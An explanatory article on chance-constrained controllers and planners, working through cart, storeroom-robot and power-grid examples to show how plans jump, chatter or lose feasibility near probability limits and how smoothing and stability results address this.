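# Unstable decisions near probability limits in chance-constrained controllers

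## How a probability limit enters a controller's decisions

A chance constraint requires that the probability of an unwanted event not exceed a stated number, called the risk limit and written ε. Oguri (2024), in *Chance-Constrained Control for Safe Spacecraft Autonomy*, writes the constraint as P(safe) ≥ 1 − ε, so a spacecraft with ε = 0.01 must stay safe with a probability of at least 99%. Engineers build such constraints into controllers, the programs that repeatedly decide what a machine does next. A plan that meets every constraint is a feasible plan, and the set of all such plans is the feasible set. A chance-constrained controller searches the feasible set for the plan that best meets its objective. The risk limit acts as a cutoff, a probability at which a decision rule changes what it permits. With ε = 0.01, the controller can choose a plan with an estimated risk of 0.99% but not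 one with 1.01%, however much better the second plan meets the objective.

Chance constraints come from operations research, the mathematical study of planning in industry. Charnes and Cooper (1959) introduced them in *Chance-Constrained Programming* for planning over time under uncertainty, with an industrial example. In *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006) credit the idea to a paper by Charnes, Cooper and Symonds, to Miller and Wagner, and to Prékopa. They describe a chance constraint as a compromise, since a constraint that must hold for every possible value of the uncertain data can be too costly or impossible to meet.

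In control, uncertainty comes mostly from disturbances, the random pushes that make a machine's next state (its position and speed, say) differ from the predicted one. The main source for a small aircraft is turbulence. For a spacecraft, Oguri lists navigation errors, engine burns that miss their intended size or direction, and imperfect models of the forces at work. If a disturbance has a known maximum, an engineer can require plans that survive the worst case. But the Gaussian distribution, the usual model of noise, has no maximum, so even a very wide safety margin leaves some probability of a violation. For this reason, Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) argue in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* that passengers of an automated aircraft must accept some risk and should be able to specify how much.

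### A cart and a painted line

Suppose that a warehouse cart carries boxes from a wall towards a line on the floor 10 metres away. People work beyond the line, so the cart must not cross it. The closer the cart stops, the shorter the walk to fetch the boxes, and the cost of a plan therefore falls as the planned stopping point x moves out from the wall. The cart actually stops at x + w, where w is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ. With b for the position of the line, the chance constraint is

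P(x + w > b) ≤ ε.

The cart crosses the line when w is larger than b − x. Dividing by σ turns this into a question about the standard Gaussian, the one with standard deviation 1. Let z be the value that a standard Gaussian exceeds with probability exactly ε. The constraint then holds exactly when (b − x)/σ is at least z, which is the same as

x ≤ b − zσ.

The constraint is now an ordinary limit on x, with no probability in it. Charnes and Cooper (1963) named this kind of replacement a deterministic equivalent in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*. Ono and colleagues use the same step for a state with many components and a straight boundary. The margin is again z times a standard deviation, in this case that of the state's error perpendicular to the boundary.

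With b = 10, σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, z is 2.326 and the cart may aim no further than 7.674 metres. Cost falls up to that point, so the lowest-cost feasible plan is to aim exactly there. If the engineers revise σ to 1.05, the limit on x drops to 7.557 metres. The same 5% revision at other risk limits gives the following results.

| ε | z | Limit on x, σ = 1 | Limit on x, σ = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.282 | 8.718 | 8.654 |
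| 0.01 | 2.326 | 7.674 | 7.557 |
| 0.001 | 3.090 | 6.910 | 6.755 |
| 0.0001 | 3.719 | 6.281 | 6.095 |

In every row, the plan moves by less than 20 centimetres, and a smaller revision to the estimate would move it proportionally less. A hard probability limit does not by itself cause a plan jump, which is a large change in the chosen plan after a small change in an estimate.

The estimated probability is much more sensitive to an error in σ than the plan is. A cart that aims at 7.674 because it assumes σ is 1 has a 1.34% probability of crossing the line if σ is actually 1.05. At ε = 0.0001, the same error raises the risk from one crossing in 10,000 trips to about two. The old plan breaks the limit, sometimes by a large factor, but the cart can satisfy the limit by moving its target a few centimetres.

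Most controllers that use such limits plan more than once. In model predictive control (MPC), the controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first, then measures and plans again. If the cart's trip takes four steps, each adding an independent error with standard deviation 0.5 metres, the variances add, so at the start σ is √(4 × 0.25) = 1 metre and the cart must aim no further than 7.674 metres. After one step, three steps of error remain, so σ falls to 0.866 and the limit moves out to 7.985. With one step to go, the limit is 8.837. If the cart can always correct its position in time, it ends up more than a metre nearer the line than a cart that plans once, and still crosses the line on only 1% of trips.

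Planners that compute the whole plan in advance can recover part of this benefit. Ono and colleagues add a feedback term to the planned control, proportional to the difference between the actual and planned states. With a suitable feedback gain, the uncertainty stops growing from step to step.

### One step or the whole task

A limit can apply to each step or to the task as a whole. Suppose the cart drives alongside the line for 20 steps, with its steering holding σ at 1 metre throughout. If it stays 2.326 metres from the line, it meets a 1% limit at each step. If the errors at different steps were independent, its probability of crossing at least once would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, a 2025 paper, makes the same criticism of earlier MPC schemes, because a limit on each predicted time point does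 not guarantee that the actual trajectory meets the same limit.

Boole's inequality connects the two kinds of limit. It states that the probability of at least one of several events is no larger than the sum of their separate probabilities:

P(A₁ or A₂ or … or A_N) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(A_N).

If the per-step limits add up to at most ε, the probability of crossing the line in at least one step of the task is also at most ε, whether or not the errors are independent. For the cart, a 1% limit on the whole task becomes 0.05% per step. This raises z to 3.291, and the cart has to stay nearly a metre further from the line.

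Splitting the risk equally among the steps is seldom best. Ono and colleagues explain this with a racing car that must keep its probability of hitting a wall below 0.1%. A narrow margin at the corner shortens the lap but one on the straight does not, so a good driver uses the permitted risk at the corner. Their method, risk allocation, lets the planner choose the split together with the path. If one of the cart's 20 steps mattered most, the planner could give it 0.9% and divide the remaining 0.1% equally among the other 19. The margin would then be 2.37 metres at the important step and 3.88 metres elsewhere.

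Boole's inequality also wastes some of the permitted risk, because it counts a run with two violations twice. Ono and colleagues calculate how much. If no two violations can occur together, nothing is wasted. If the constraints all fail together or not at all, the true risk is only ε/N, which is 0.05% for 20 steps and a 1% limit. If violations are independent, the true risk is about 0.995%, and the waste is negligible. Ono and colleagues expect practical problems to be closer to the cases with little waste, since hitting one obstacle does not usually mean hitting another. That expectation suits a flight past scattered obstacles better than a cart beside a long line, where a drift across the line at one step may well last into the next.

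Operations researchers studied joint constraints early. *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* restricts the joint probability of several random events and examines whether the resulting problem has the concavity that most solution methods need. Among recent MPC schemes, *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) sets a limit over the whole run and computes the necessary margins beforehand, so the controller does no extra computation during the run.

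A probability also depends on the information the controller has when it computes it. Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene (2025), in *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires*, require each predicted state to be safe with probability 1 − ε given the state the controller has just measured. Other schemes require this only given the state at the start of the run. A cart pushed to 9.9 metres does not violate the second requirement, which allows for a few bad runs, but its next plan may still be dangerous.

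### When the feasible set is convex

The cart's plan moved smoothly because its feasible set, every stopping point up to 7.674, is a single interval whose end moves gradually as σ changes. This set is convex, meaning that every plan on the straight line between two feasible plans is also feasible. When a convex set changes gradually and the cost is strictly convex (the average of two different plans always costs less than the average of their costs), there is one best plan and it also moves gradually. Under a linear cost, the best plan can still move from one corner of the set to another when an edge tilts, but the plans between those corners are feasible and cost nearly the same.

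A linear constraint with Gaussian noise gives a convex feasible set when ε is below one half. The condition on ε matters only when the plan affects the size of the noise, as when a faster cart stops less precisely. The constraint then has the form m(x) + z·s(x) ≤ b, where m(x) is the average outcome of plan x and s(x) is its standard deviation. For linear constraints s(x) is convex, so z·s(x) is also convex as long as z is positive. If ε is above one half, z is negative, z·s(x) is concave, and the feasible set may not be convex. Ono and colleagues assume ε ≤ 0.5 to ensure convexity and remark that hardly any user would accept a higher risk.

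Prékopa proved a much more general result, which Nemirovski and Shapiro cite, for log-concave distributions, those whose density has a concave logarithm. The Gaussian and uniform distributions are log-concave, but a distribution with two separate peaks is not. If the random quantity has a log-concave distribution and the safe pairs of plan and random outcome form a convex set, then the feasible set is convex at every ε. Some feasible sets that are not convex at moderate risk limits become convex when ε is small enough. *Eventual convexity for separable chance constraints with skewed generalized hyperbolic random variables* (2026) extends this "eventual convexity" to a family of skewed distributions, for constraints in which the plan and the noise are on opposite sides of the inequality.

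A chance constraint can define a convex feasible set even when its probability is hard to compute. Nemirovski and Shapiro describe the combination of convexity and easy computation as rare. In their example, a linear constraint has coefficients distributed uniformly in a box. The feasible set is convex for ε below one half, but unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute the probability accurately in reasonable time as the dimension grows.

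Obstacles make the feasible set nonconvex at any risk limit. Ono and colleagues describe the inside of a triangle by three linear inequalities that must all hold, and the outside by three of which at least one must hold. The "at least one" condition breaks the feasible set into pieces. Paths to the left and right of a pillar can both be feasible while the path halfway between them runs into the pillar. Their planner splits the problem into convex subproblems and searches among these for the optimal plan. The pieces remain separate, so the optimal plan can still move from one to another.

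Discrete options have the same effect. If the cart can unload only at platforms at 5 and 7.6 metres, it stops at 7.6 metres when σ = 1, because the limit is 7.674 metres. When σ = 1.05, the limit falls to 7.557 metres and the cart has to stop at 5 metres. The switch happens at σ = 1.032. The 5% increase in σ moves the planned stop by 2.6 metres, compared with 12 centimetres on an open floor.

Mixture distributions are a less visible cause of nonconvexity. A Gaussian mixture describes noise that comes from one of several Gaussians, such as one for calm air and one for gusts, and with enough components it can approximate any density. *On Solving Chance-Constrained Models with Gaussian Mixture Distribution* (Dey, Mehrotra and Subramanyam, 2025) gives an example with two decision variables and two equally likely Gaussians that have the same mean but different spreads. Even in this small problem,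 the chance constraint is nonconvex. The paper's method solves problems with 100 random coefficients and ten components in a minute or less, but takes up to 18 hours on the largest problems. These times can suit a planner that runs overnight, but they are too long for a controller that replans every second.

The last cause is finite sampling. When no formula for the probability exists, engineers draw random disturbances and count how many would break the rule. With 500 samples and ε = 0.01, a plan may fail on at most five. The feasible set is then a union of sets, one for each choice of five samples to ignore, each containing the plans that satisfy the rule on the other 495. The union may not be convex even if each set is. The count also changes in whole steps, so one more failure can take a plan from 1.0% to 1.2% and out of the feasible set. For the cart on an open floor, whose feasible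 set is still an interval, the limit on x becomes 10 minus the sixth-largest sampled error. This limit varies between batches of 500 with a standard deviation of about 17 centimetres, which is larger than the effect of the 5% revision of σ. Dey and colleagues warn of this instability in small samples, and in their tests the sample-based method failed to give usable solutions even on the smaller problems.

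One way to restore convexity is to require the plan to satisfy the constraints for every sample, which works if the underlying constraints are convex. But it can require many samples. Nemirovski and Shapiro quote a bound under which a problem with 200 decision variables and a 1% risk limit needs 285,063 samples for 99% confidence that the resulting plan meets the limit.

### Four kinds of trouble near the limit

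Plan jumps occur when the feasible set is in separate pieces, as it is for the cart with two platforms or for a robot that must choose between a narrow gap and a detour. Chattering is repeated switching between plans because noise keeps moving an estimate across a switching point. The cart would do this if its running estimate of σ wavered around 1.03. Recursive feasibility means that a controller with a feasible plan now will also have one at every later step. A cart that can back up by only 1 metre per step loses this property when a push carries it to 9.9 metres, because it can then aim no lower than 8.9 and the limit for the next step is 8.837. Where disturbances have a maximum size, engineers can prevent this by constraint tightening, which means planning against a stricter constraint than the real one. Time inconsistency means that the same rule later rejects a plan that was best at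 the start, though nothing unforeseen has happened. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) analyses a problem of Haviv's in which the best policy from one state is no longer the best from a state it leads to.

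## A robot choosing between a narrow gap and a detour

A robot has to cross a storeroom divided by a row of shelves. It can drive through a gap in the row at a cost of 10 (in metres of travel, say) or round the end of the row at a cost of 25. In the gap it has 1 metre of clearance on each side. Its sideways position error at the shelves is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so the probability of hitting a shelf is

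P(|error| > 1) = 2(1 − Φ(1/σ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below z. The detour has so much room that its risk is negligible. With ε = 1%, the robot takes the gap whenever the gap's risk is at most 1%. In the table below, the third column gives the distance from the centre line within which the planned path must stay to meet the limit.

| σ (m) | Risk on the centre line | Room for the path | Plan | Cost |
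|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.380 | 0.850% | 8 cm | gap | 10 |
| 0.385 | 0.939% | 5 cm | gap | 10 |
| 0.388 | 0.996% | 1 cm | gap | 10 |
| 0.389 | 1.015% | none | detour | 25 |
| 0.400 | 1.242% | none | detour | 25 |

The plan switches from the gap to the detour just above σ = 0.388 metres, where a one-millimetre increase in σ raises the cost by 15. The same increase would make the cart on the open floor stop about 2 millimetres shorter. The robot cannot make such a small adjustment because every path between the gap and the end of the row runs into a shelf.

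At the switch, the risk rises by only about two collisions in 10,000 trips. Refusing the gap adds 15 to the cost of each trip and avoids about one collision in 100 trips, or roughly 1,500 per collision avoided. This is worthwhile only if a collision costs more than that. A risk limit doesn't include the cost of a collision, unlike the price on risk in the power-grid case.

### Estimating the gap's risk by simulation

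A robot whose wheels slip and whose sensors drift rarely has an exact formula for its risk, but its planner can estimate the risk by simulating the passage many times and counting the collisions. Suppose the gap's true risk is 0.95% (σ = 0.3856), which makes the gap feasible under the 1% limit, and the planner runs 1,000 simulations. These produce 9.5 collisions on average, and the planner rejects the gap if it counts 11 or more, which happens 35% of the time. The standard error of the estimate, √(p(1 − p)/N) for a true risk p and N simulations, is 0.31 percentage points, about six times the 0.05-point difference between the true risk and the limit.

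For the estimate to fall on the correct side of ε with a probability of 95%, N has to be about

1.645² × p(1 − p)/(p − ε)².

| True risk of the gap | Chance that 1,000 simulations give the wrong plan | Simulations needed for the right plan 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85% | 24% | 10,000 |
| 0.95% | 35% | 102,000 |
| 0.99% | 40% | 2.7 million |
| 1.24% | 30% | 5,700 |

Halving the distance to the limit roughly quadruples the number of simulations. At a risk of exactly 1%, no number settles the question.

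If the designers know that the error is Gaussian, they can use fewer measurements by estimating σ from measured errors and putting it into the formula. An estimate of σ from n measurements has a standard error of about σ/√(2n). Telling a σ of 0.3856 from the switching point with the same reliability then takes about 29,000 measurements, under a third of what counting needs. If the error is not Gaussian, the formula gives the wrong risk however many measurements the designers take. The Gaussian assumption is also hard to check, because a 1% risk depends on the tails of the distribution, where they have the least data.

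Sampling error matters more when the robot replans. If it approaches the shelves in 20 steps and runs 1,000 new simulations at each, two successive decisions differ with probability 2 × 0.354 × 0.646, or 46%. On average the robot changes its plan almost nine times. Its true risk stays the same throughout, so this chattering comes entirely from the estimate. With 102,000 simulations per step, the robot would still change its plan about twice. It could also pool the simulations from every step, but after 20 steps it would have only 20,000 and would still reject the gap more than one time in five. Pooling also assumes that the risk stays the same during the approach. Hysteresis, discussed in the case of the vehicle with noisy measurements, makes the robot slower to switch without changing the estimate.

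### The p-Sulu planner

The robot above compares two fixed routes, but a planner that shapes its path to fit the samples can do much worse. Ono and colleagues tested Blackmore's earlier method, Particle Control, which searches for the path that best meets its objective while failing on no more than the permitted share of the samples. Over 100 problems with a randomly placed obstacle and a 1% limit, paths planned with 100 samples failed 12.4% of the time on average, as measured with a million new simulations per path.

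This happens because the method searches a continuum of paths and finds one that passes between the obstacle and these particular samples. Bad luck with one fixed path cannot explain it, since a path with a 12.4% risk would fail at most once in 100 independent trials only about three times in 100,000. The paths also had slightly lower objective values than those of the other methods, because they broke the limit. More samples would help, but on one test problem 300 samples took 4,596 seconds of computation, and 1,000 exhausted the computer's memory.

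Ono and colleagues' own method, the p-Sulu planner, uses the Gaussian formula and Boole's inequality instead of samples, so the same inputs always give the same answer. On the same 100 problems, its paths failed 0.95% of the time. Splitting the permitted risk equally also avoids sampling noise, but the resulting paths failed only 0.022% of the time and were about 8% worse on the planning objective. A planner that overstated the gap's risk by that factor, about 46, would abandon the gap at σ = 0.27 metres instead of 0.388, but it would still switch abruptly.

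Ono and colleagues then ran the full planner on a vehicle that has to pass two waypoints and reach its goal within 15 minutes without hitting obstacles. They set three risk limits and simulated each plan 10 million times.

| Risk limit | Simulated failure rate | Failures in 10 million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.53% | 953,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.0964% | 9,640 |
| 0.001% | 0.00095% | 95 |

The routes leave more room around the obstacles as the risk limit falls. An earlier planner that ignores uncertainty leaves no margin, and its path hits an obstacle 94.1% of the time. All three plans use nearly all of the risk they are allowed. In the last row, simulation alone cannot confirm that the plan meets the limit, because the limit allows 100 failures in 10 million runs and the count was 95, with a standard error of about 10. The assurance that the plan meets the limit comes from Boole's inequality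 and the Gaussian model, and it covers only the moments at which the planner checks the position. Ono and colleagues note that a path can cut across an obstacle between two of these moments. Constraint tightening can prevent this.

The plan jump appears in their indoor test, which closely resembles the storeroom. A vehicle must cross a room in three to five seconds, either straight through a narrow passage between a wall and an obstacle or the long way round. The planner minimizes total acceleration, which is roughly proportional to fuel use. With a 10% limit it takes the passage, and the total is 1.21. With a 1% limit it takes the detour, at 3.64, and with 0.1% it takes a slightly wider detour, at 3.84. The planner therefore switches routes somewhere between 10% and 1%, which triples the total, while tightening the limit from 1% to 0.1% adds only 5%. The test varied the limit and kept the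 noise the same, but more noise under a fixed limit would affect the passage similarly, because both changes require wider margins. The planner took between 13 and 85 seconds to compute each plan, longer than the trip itself, and it planned only once, so the test could not produce chattering.

### When a small error stays small

*Stability Analysis for Stochastic Programs* (Römisch and Schultz, 1991) examines in general how a chance-constrained problem changes when its probability distribution is slightly wrong, and reduces this to a simpler question about the risk limit. Let C(ε) be the set of plans whose true risk is at most ε, and suppose that the estimated risk of every plan is within *a* of its true risk. Any plan with a true risk of at most ε − *a* then passes the estimated test, and any plan that passes has a true risk of at most ε + *a*. The estimated feasible set therefore lies between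 C(ε − *a*) and C(ε + *a*), so the error in the distribution changes the feasible set no more than moving the limit by *a* would.

Their regularity condition requires that, near the best plan and for limits near ε, the distance from a plan to the set C(ε) changes at most in proportion to the change in ε. Informally, if tightening the limit a little rules out the best plan, another feasible plan must remain close by. If the condition holds and the cost itself has no jumps, the error in the best value is at most a constant times a, and the best plans under the estimate lie near the true ones. Both guarantees hold only for errors below some threshold δ, and they concern the best plans in a neighbourhood of the original one.

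When the problem is convex, the condition holds if at least one plan has a risk strictly below the limit. Henrion and Römisch (2004) restate a theorem of this kind in *Hölder and Lipschitz stability of solution sets in programs with probabilistic constraints*. Only the true problem has to be convex, so the theorem also covers estimates from samples, which usually make the feasible set nonconvex. This matters because the true distribution is generally unknown and engineers solve the problem with an estimate, as Henrion (1998) points out in *Qualitative Stability of Convex Programs with Probabilistic Constraints*.

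In a convex problem, one strictly feasible plan is enough because the planner can move towards it. If the estimate pushes the best plan just over the limit, every step along the straight line to the strictly feasible plan makes the plan safer, so a small correction restores feasibility and the cost rises only slightly. For the cart on the open floor, a stop at 5 metres is strictly feasible. A 5% error in σ changes the distribution function of the cart's error by at most 1.2 percentage points, and the cart corrects for this by moving 12 centimetres.

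The best plan can be more sensitive than the best value to errors in the distribution. Henrion and Römisch measure the error by the Kolmogorov distance, the largest difference between two cumulative distribution functions. The best value changes at most in proportion to this distance. They prove that the best plan moves at most in proportion to its square root if the constraints are linear, the cost function is linear or convex quadratic, and the distribution function is curved enough near the best plan. Reducing the error by a factor of 100 then reduces the bound on the plan's movement only by a factor of 10. They show by example that the square-root bound cannot be improved in general and that sampled distributions can lead to errors of this size in the plan. When only one number is random, as with the cart, the plan also moves at most in proportion to the distance.

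Henrion and Römisch illustrate the difference with two independent standard Gaussians, ξ₁ and ξ₂. The task is to minimize x₁ + x₂ while ξ₁ ≤ x₁ and ξ₂ ≤ x₂ both hold with probability at least one half. The best choice is about 0.55 for each. They simulated several thousand samples, each containing up to a few hundred observations, and solved the problem both by fitting a Gaussian to each sample and by counting observations directly. Both answers approached the true plan as the distribution error shrank. With the fitted Gaussian, the error in the plan stayed in proportion to the distribution error. With direct counting, the ratio of plan error to distribution error could grow as the distribution error approached zero. A robot that knows the form of its noise can therefore fit it to get a better estimate of the distribution and a plan that depends more smoothly on that estimate.

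### Checking the condition on the gap

The plan jumps between the gap and the detour even though the storeroom problem passes the test for convex problems, since the detour is strictly feasible. The problem is not convex. The straight line from the gap to the detour passes through the shelves, so the robot cannot move gradually towards safety. Römisch and Schultz's condition does not require convexity and gives the right answer here.

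At σ = 0.38, the gap's risk is 0.85%, so the gap stays in the feasible set for every limit near 1%. The condition therefore holds, and small errors do no harm. The condition also holds at σ = 0.40, where the best plan is the detour, which stays feasible however the limit moves. It fails only at σ of about 0.3882, where the gap's risk is exactly 1%. There the gap belongs to C(1%) but not to C(0.9999%), and the distance from the gap to the nearest feasible plan jumps from zero to the whole distance to the detour. Because this jump occurs however slightly the limit is lowered, no constant of proportionality can bound it.

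A real robot will almost never have the exact value of σ at which the failure occurs, but δ, the size of the error that the guarantee tolerates, shrinks as σ approaches that value. At σ = 0.38, the robot's plan tolerates any error below 0.15 percentage points in the estimated risk. At 0.385 it tolerates an error of 0.06 points, and at 0.388 only 0.004. The standard error of the 1,000 simulations is about 0.3 points, which is too large in all three cases. For convex problems, Römisch and Schultz also bound the probability that sampling gives a best value far from the true one. The number of samples their bound requires grows as 1/δ² when δ is small, the same square law as in the table of simulations.

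As the gap closes, the room for the path shrinks from 8 centimetres to 5 and then to 1. At the switching point only the centre line is left, and its risk equals the limit, so no path through the gap is strictly feasible. An engineer can see how close the route is to disappearing by tracking the lowest risk that any path through the gap achieves. The risk of the chosen path is less useful for this because it may sit at the limit even when the route is in no danger of disappearing. *Metric regularity and quantitative stability in stochastic programs with probabilistic constraints* (1999) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for this kind of regularity that also apply to quite general nonconvex and nonsmooth constraints.

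If no alternative route exists, the same failure leaves the robot with no plan at all. *Approximating Rockafellians Mitigate Distributional Perturbations* (Tian and Royset, 2025) gives a minimal example. A constraint requires one of two equally likely outcomes to have a probability of at least one half. The true probability exactly meets this limit, and the best cost is zero. If the probability is estimated at 0.499, no plan is feasible, and any underestimate, however small, has the same effect.

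The usual protection is to plan against a somewhat worse distribution than the estimated one. A robot that allows for a σ 5% above its estimate would take the detour from σ = 0.370 onwards. It would rarely enter the gap by mistake, but its choice would still jump between the two routes, and its planning cost would be 15 higher on each trip where it took the detour although the gap was permitted. Tian and Royset warn that such pessimism can raise the planning cost or remove every feasible plan when constraints are tight. They instead let the planner exceed the estimated limit slightly, with a penalty that rises as the estimate improves. They prove, without the regularity condition, that the resulting plans approach the true best plans as the error vanishes. With a fixed, imperfect estimate, however, the planner may choose a gap whose true risk is above 1%.

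### Nonconvexity without an obstacle

Gaussian-mixture noise can divide the feasible set much as the shelves do, even under a single linear constraint. Suppose a cart must carry four boxes, x₁ on its left rack and x₂ on its right. The strain on the axle is ξ₁x₁ + ξ₂x₂, and it may exceed 1 on at most 1% of trips. On ordinary trips, ξ₁ and ξ₂ are close to zero. On 0.6% of trips, the left wheels hit a rut and ξ₁ is close to 1. On another 0.6%, the right wheels hit a rut and ξ₂ is close to 1.

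With all four boxes on the left, the strain is too high only when the left wheels hit a rut, so the risk is 0.6%. The risk is also 0.6% with all four on the right. With two boxes on each side, the strain is about 2 in either rut, so the risk is 1.2%. The plan halfway between two feasible plans is therefore infeasible, even though the constraint is linear and there is no obstacle in the cart's path. If the left rack is quicker to load and the estimated frequency of left-hand ruts rises from 0.9% to 1.1%, the best plan switches from all four boxes on the left to all four on the right.

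The noise is milder in the two-variable example of Dey and colleagues. Both Gaussians have mean (0.875, 1.784) and nearly the same two axes. The variances along those axes are 1.15 and 0.65 for one Gaussian, and 1.47 and 0.33 for the other. The constraint requires ξ₁x₁ + ξ₂x₂ to stay below 6.7. With equal weights and equal means, the feasible set becomes convex again once ε is below about 4%, so a controller with a 1% limit would not have a problem in this example. The cart does have one, because each rut is rarer than the limit, so a plan can fail completely in one of them and still satisfy the constraint. Dey and colleagues mention an earlier convex method, for a restricted family of mixtures, that is exact only if ε is at most half the weight of the rarest component. For the cart, that means a limit of 0.3%, at which the feasible set is convex but contains no plan that carries four boxes.

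## Power-grid dispatch with a smoothed count of violations

Grid operators decide how much each power station will generate before they know how much wind power will arrive. If the wind differs from the forecast, the flows on the transmission lines change, and a line may have to carry more than its rating allows. A single transmission line poses the same problem as the cart and the painted line. Suppose a line can carry 100 megawatts and errors in the wind forecast give its flow a standard deviation of 10 megawatts. To keep the risk of an overload below 5%, the operator can plan a flow of at most 100 − 1.645 × 10, or about 83.6 megawatts. A more expensive station on the other side of the line has to supply the rest of the power.

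A grid has many lines, and one forecast error can overload several of them. *DC Optimal Power Flow with Joint Chance Constraints* (Peña-Ordieres, Molzahn and colleagues, 2019) therefore puts a single 5% limit on the probability that any line or generator leaves its permitted range. The planner minimizes the expected cost of generation by choosing each generator's planned output and the share of any imbalance that it will cover. If demand minus renewable output turns out 50 megawatts above the forecast, a generator with a share of 0.2 produces 10 megawatts more. This rule imitates automatic generation control, the system that corrects generator outputs in real grids.

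"DC" refers to a linear approximation of the power-flow equations that ignores losses, sets every voltage magnitude to its nominal value and assumes that voltage angles differ little between neighbouring points of the grid. Each line's flow is then a weighted sum of the power entering and leaving the grid at each point. Most work in this area uses the same approximation. *Distributionally Robust Joint Chance-Constrained Optimal Power Flow using Relative Entropy* (2025) allows for the full AC equations, but only one of the related papers it compares does not use the linear approximation.

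### Why a sampled risk is hard to optimise

Peña-Ordieres and colleagues estimate the risk by drawing N scenarios of demand and renewable output and counting those that break a limit. With 1,000 scenarios, the estimate changes only in steps of 0.1 percentage points as any generator's output varies.

Most software for continuous optimisation relies on gradients, the rates at which the cost and the constraints change with the plan. A count of violations changes in steps, so its gradient is zero on each step and does not exist at the edges. The software therefore cannot use it to work out which generator to turn down, or by how much. Integer programming avoids gradients by assigning each scenario a yes-or-no variable and searching the combinations, but the search becomes harder as the number of scenarios grows.

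Another way is to rewrite the constraint. Let C(x, ξ) be the worst violation under plan x in scenario ξ, with a negative value when every limit holds with room to spare. Let Q(x) be the (1 − ε)-quantile of C, the value that C stays at or below with probability 1 − ε. The chance constraint P(C ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε is then the same as

Q(x) ≤ 0.

For a line, the new constraint limits a quantile in megawatts instead of a probability. This helps the solver because a probability is almost flat near 0 or 1, while the quantile keeps changing. Peña-Ordieres, Luedtke and Wächter (2019), in *Solving Chance-Constrained Problems via a Smooth Sample-Based Nonlinear Approximation*, tested both forms on a one-variable problem. A standard solver needed six iterations with the quantile, whatever range they allowed for the variable. With the probability, it needed between 6 and 36, and when they set no range, it wrongly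 reported that the problem seemed infeasible.

A quantile estimated from samples is still hard to optimize with. With 1,000 scenarios and a 5% limit, it equals the 950th smallest value of C. Its gradient depends on which scenario has that rank, and it changes abruptly when a different scenario moves into that rank. At many of these changes, the edge of the feasible set has a kink that points inwards, even if the true feasible set is convex, and drawing more scenarios adds more kinks. A solver that improves its plan step by step can stop at one of these kinks even though better plans exist.

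### Smoothing the quantile

Smoothing replaces the yes-or-no count with a function that changes gradually. Peña-Ordieres, Luedtke and Wächter use a smoothing width, written h here, and count a scenario with violation y as safe to the degree

Γ(y) = 1 if y ≤ −h,
Γ(y) = (15/16)(8/15 − u + 2u³/3 − u⁵/5), with u = y/h, if −h < y < h,
Γ(y) = 0 if y ≥ h.

A scenario exactly at the limit counts as half safe. The smoothed quantile is the number q that solves

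Γ(C(x, ξ₁) − q) + … + Γ(C(x, ξ_N) − q) = (1 − ε)N,

and the planner requires q ≤ 0. The gradient of q is a weighted average of the gradients of all scenarios whose violation lies within h of q, so no single scenario determines it. With joint constraints, C is the largest of several violations and has kinks of its own. The method handles these by solving a series of simpler quadratic problems, each valid only near the current plan.

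The choice of h involves a compromise between bias and variance. On average, smoothing has the same effect as adding an artificial random error with standard deviation h/√7 to every scenario. The cart shows how much this matters. With σ = 1 metre, ε = 1% and 500 samples, large-sample formulas give these approximate results:

| Smoothing width h | Average shift of the stopping point away from the line | Standard deviation between batches of samples |
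|---|---|---|
| none | 0 cm | 17 cm |
| 0.5 m | 4 cm | 14 cm |
| 1 m | 16 cm | 12 cm |
| 2 m | 56 cm | 10 cm |

A wider smoothing function makes the plan steadier but more cautious than the limit requires. When the width h is below about half a metre, the bias is small, but few samples fall inside the smoothing range. With h = 1 metre, about 34 of the 500 samples influence the gradient. With h = 0.1 metres, fewer than three do, so the kinks return.

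Peña-Ordieres and colleagues correct the bias by changing the constraint to q ≤ t and adjusting t. The cart with h = 1 metre would need t = 0.16 metres. They choose h to remove the spurious kinks, and reduce it in proportion to N^(−1/3) as the sample grows. For each new sample, they solve the problem, estimate the plan's true risk from a large set of fresh scenarios, adjust t, and repeat until the risk is close to 5%.

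Smoothing also made solutions steadier when Peña-Ordieres, Luedtke and Wächter tested it on choosing shares of 25 reinsurance contracts. Plans from the smoothed method had consistently lower risk than those from integer programming, and with 200 or 5,000 samples they varied much less from one set of samples to another. The comparison with 5,000 samples is less clear because the integer solver reached its ten-minute limit before proving its plans optimal.

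### Costs and violation rates on the test grids

Peña-Ordieres and colleagues tested their method on three standard grids with 14, 57 and 118 connection points. They compared it with a dispatch that ignores uncertainty and with the scenario approach, which requires a plan to satisfy every scenario in a sample of prescribed size. That size ranged from 516 scenarios on the smallest grid to about 3,000 on the largest. They ran each sample-based method on ten samples and estimated its violation rate on a million fresh scenarios. The table shows average costs in dollars, excluding runs that found no feasible plan.

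| Grid | Ignoring uncertainty | Scenario approach | Smoothed, 200 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 2,052; violations 6.1% | 2,489; violations 0.7%; 3 of 10 runs solved | 2,138; violations 5.0% |
| 57 points | 34,773; 61.8% | 35,625; 0.5%; 9 of 10 | 35,394; 5.0% |
| 118 points, low variability | 109,791; 88.6% | 112,824; 0.3%; 10 of 10 | 112,469; 5.0% |
| 118 points, high variability | 109,791; 94.3% | 122,553; 0.4%; 7 of 10 | 116,315; 5.0% |

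Ignoring uncertainty gives the cheapest dispatch, but on the two larger grids that dispatch breaks at least one limit most of the time. Keeping violations to 5% raises the cost by 2% to 6%. The scenario approach uses less than a sixth of the permitted risk, so it costs even more, by 16% on the smallest grid and by less than 1% on two of the others. In 11 of its 40 runs it found no feasible plan, although the smoothed method showed that feasible plans existed.

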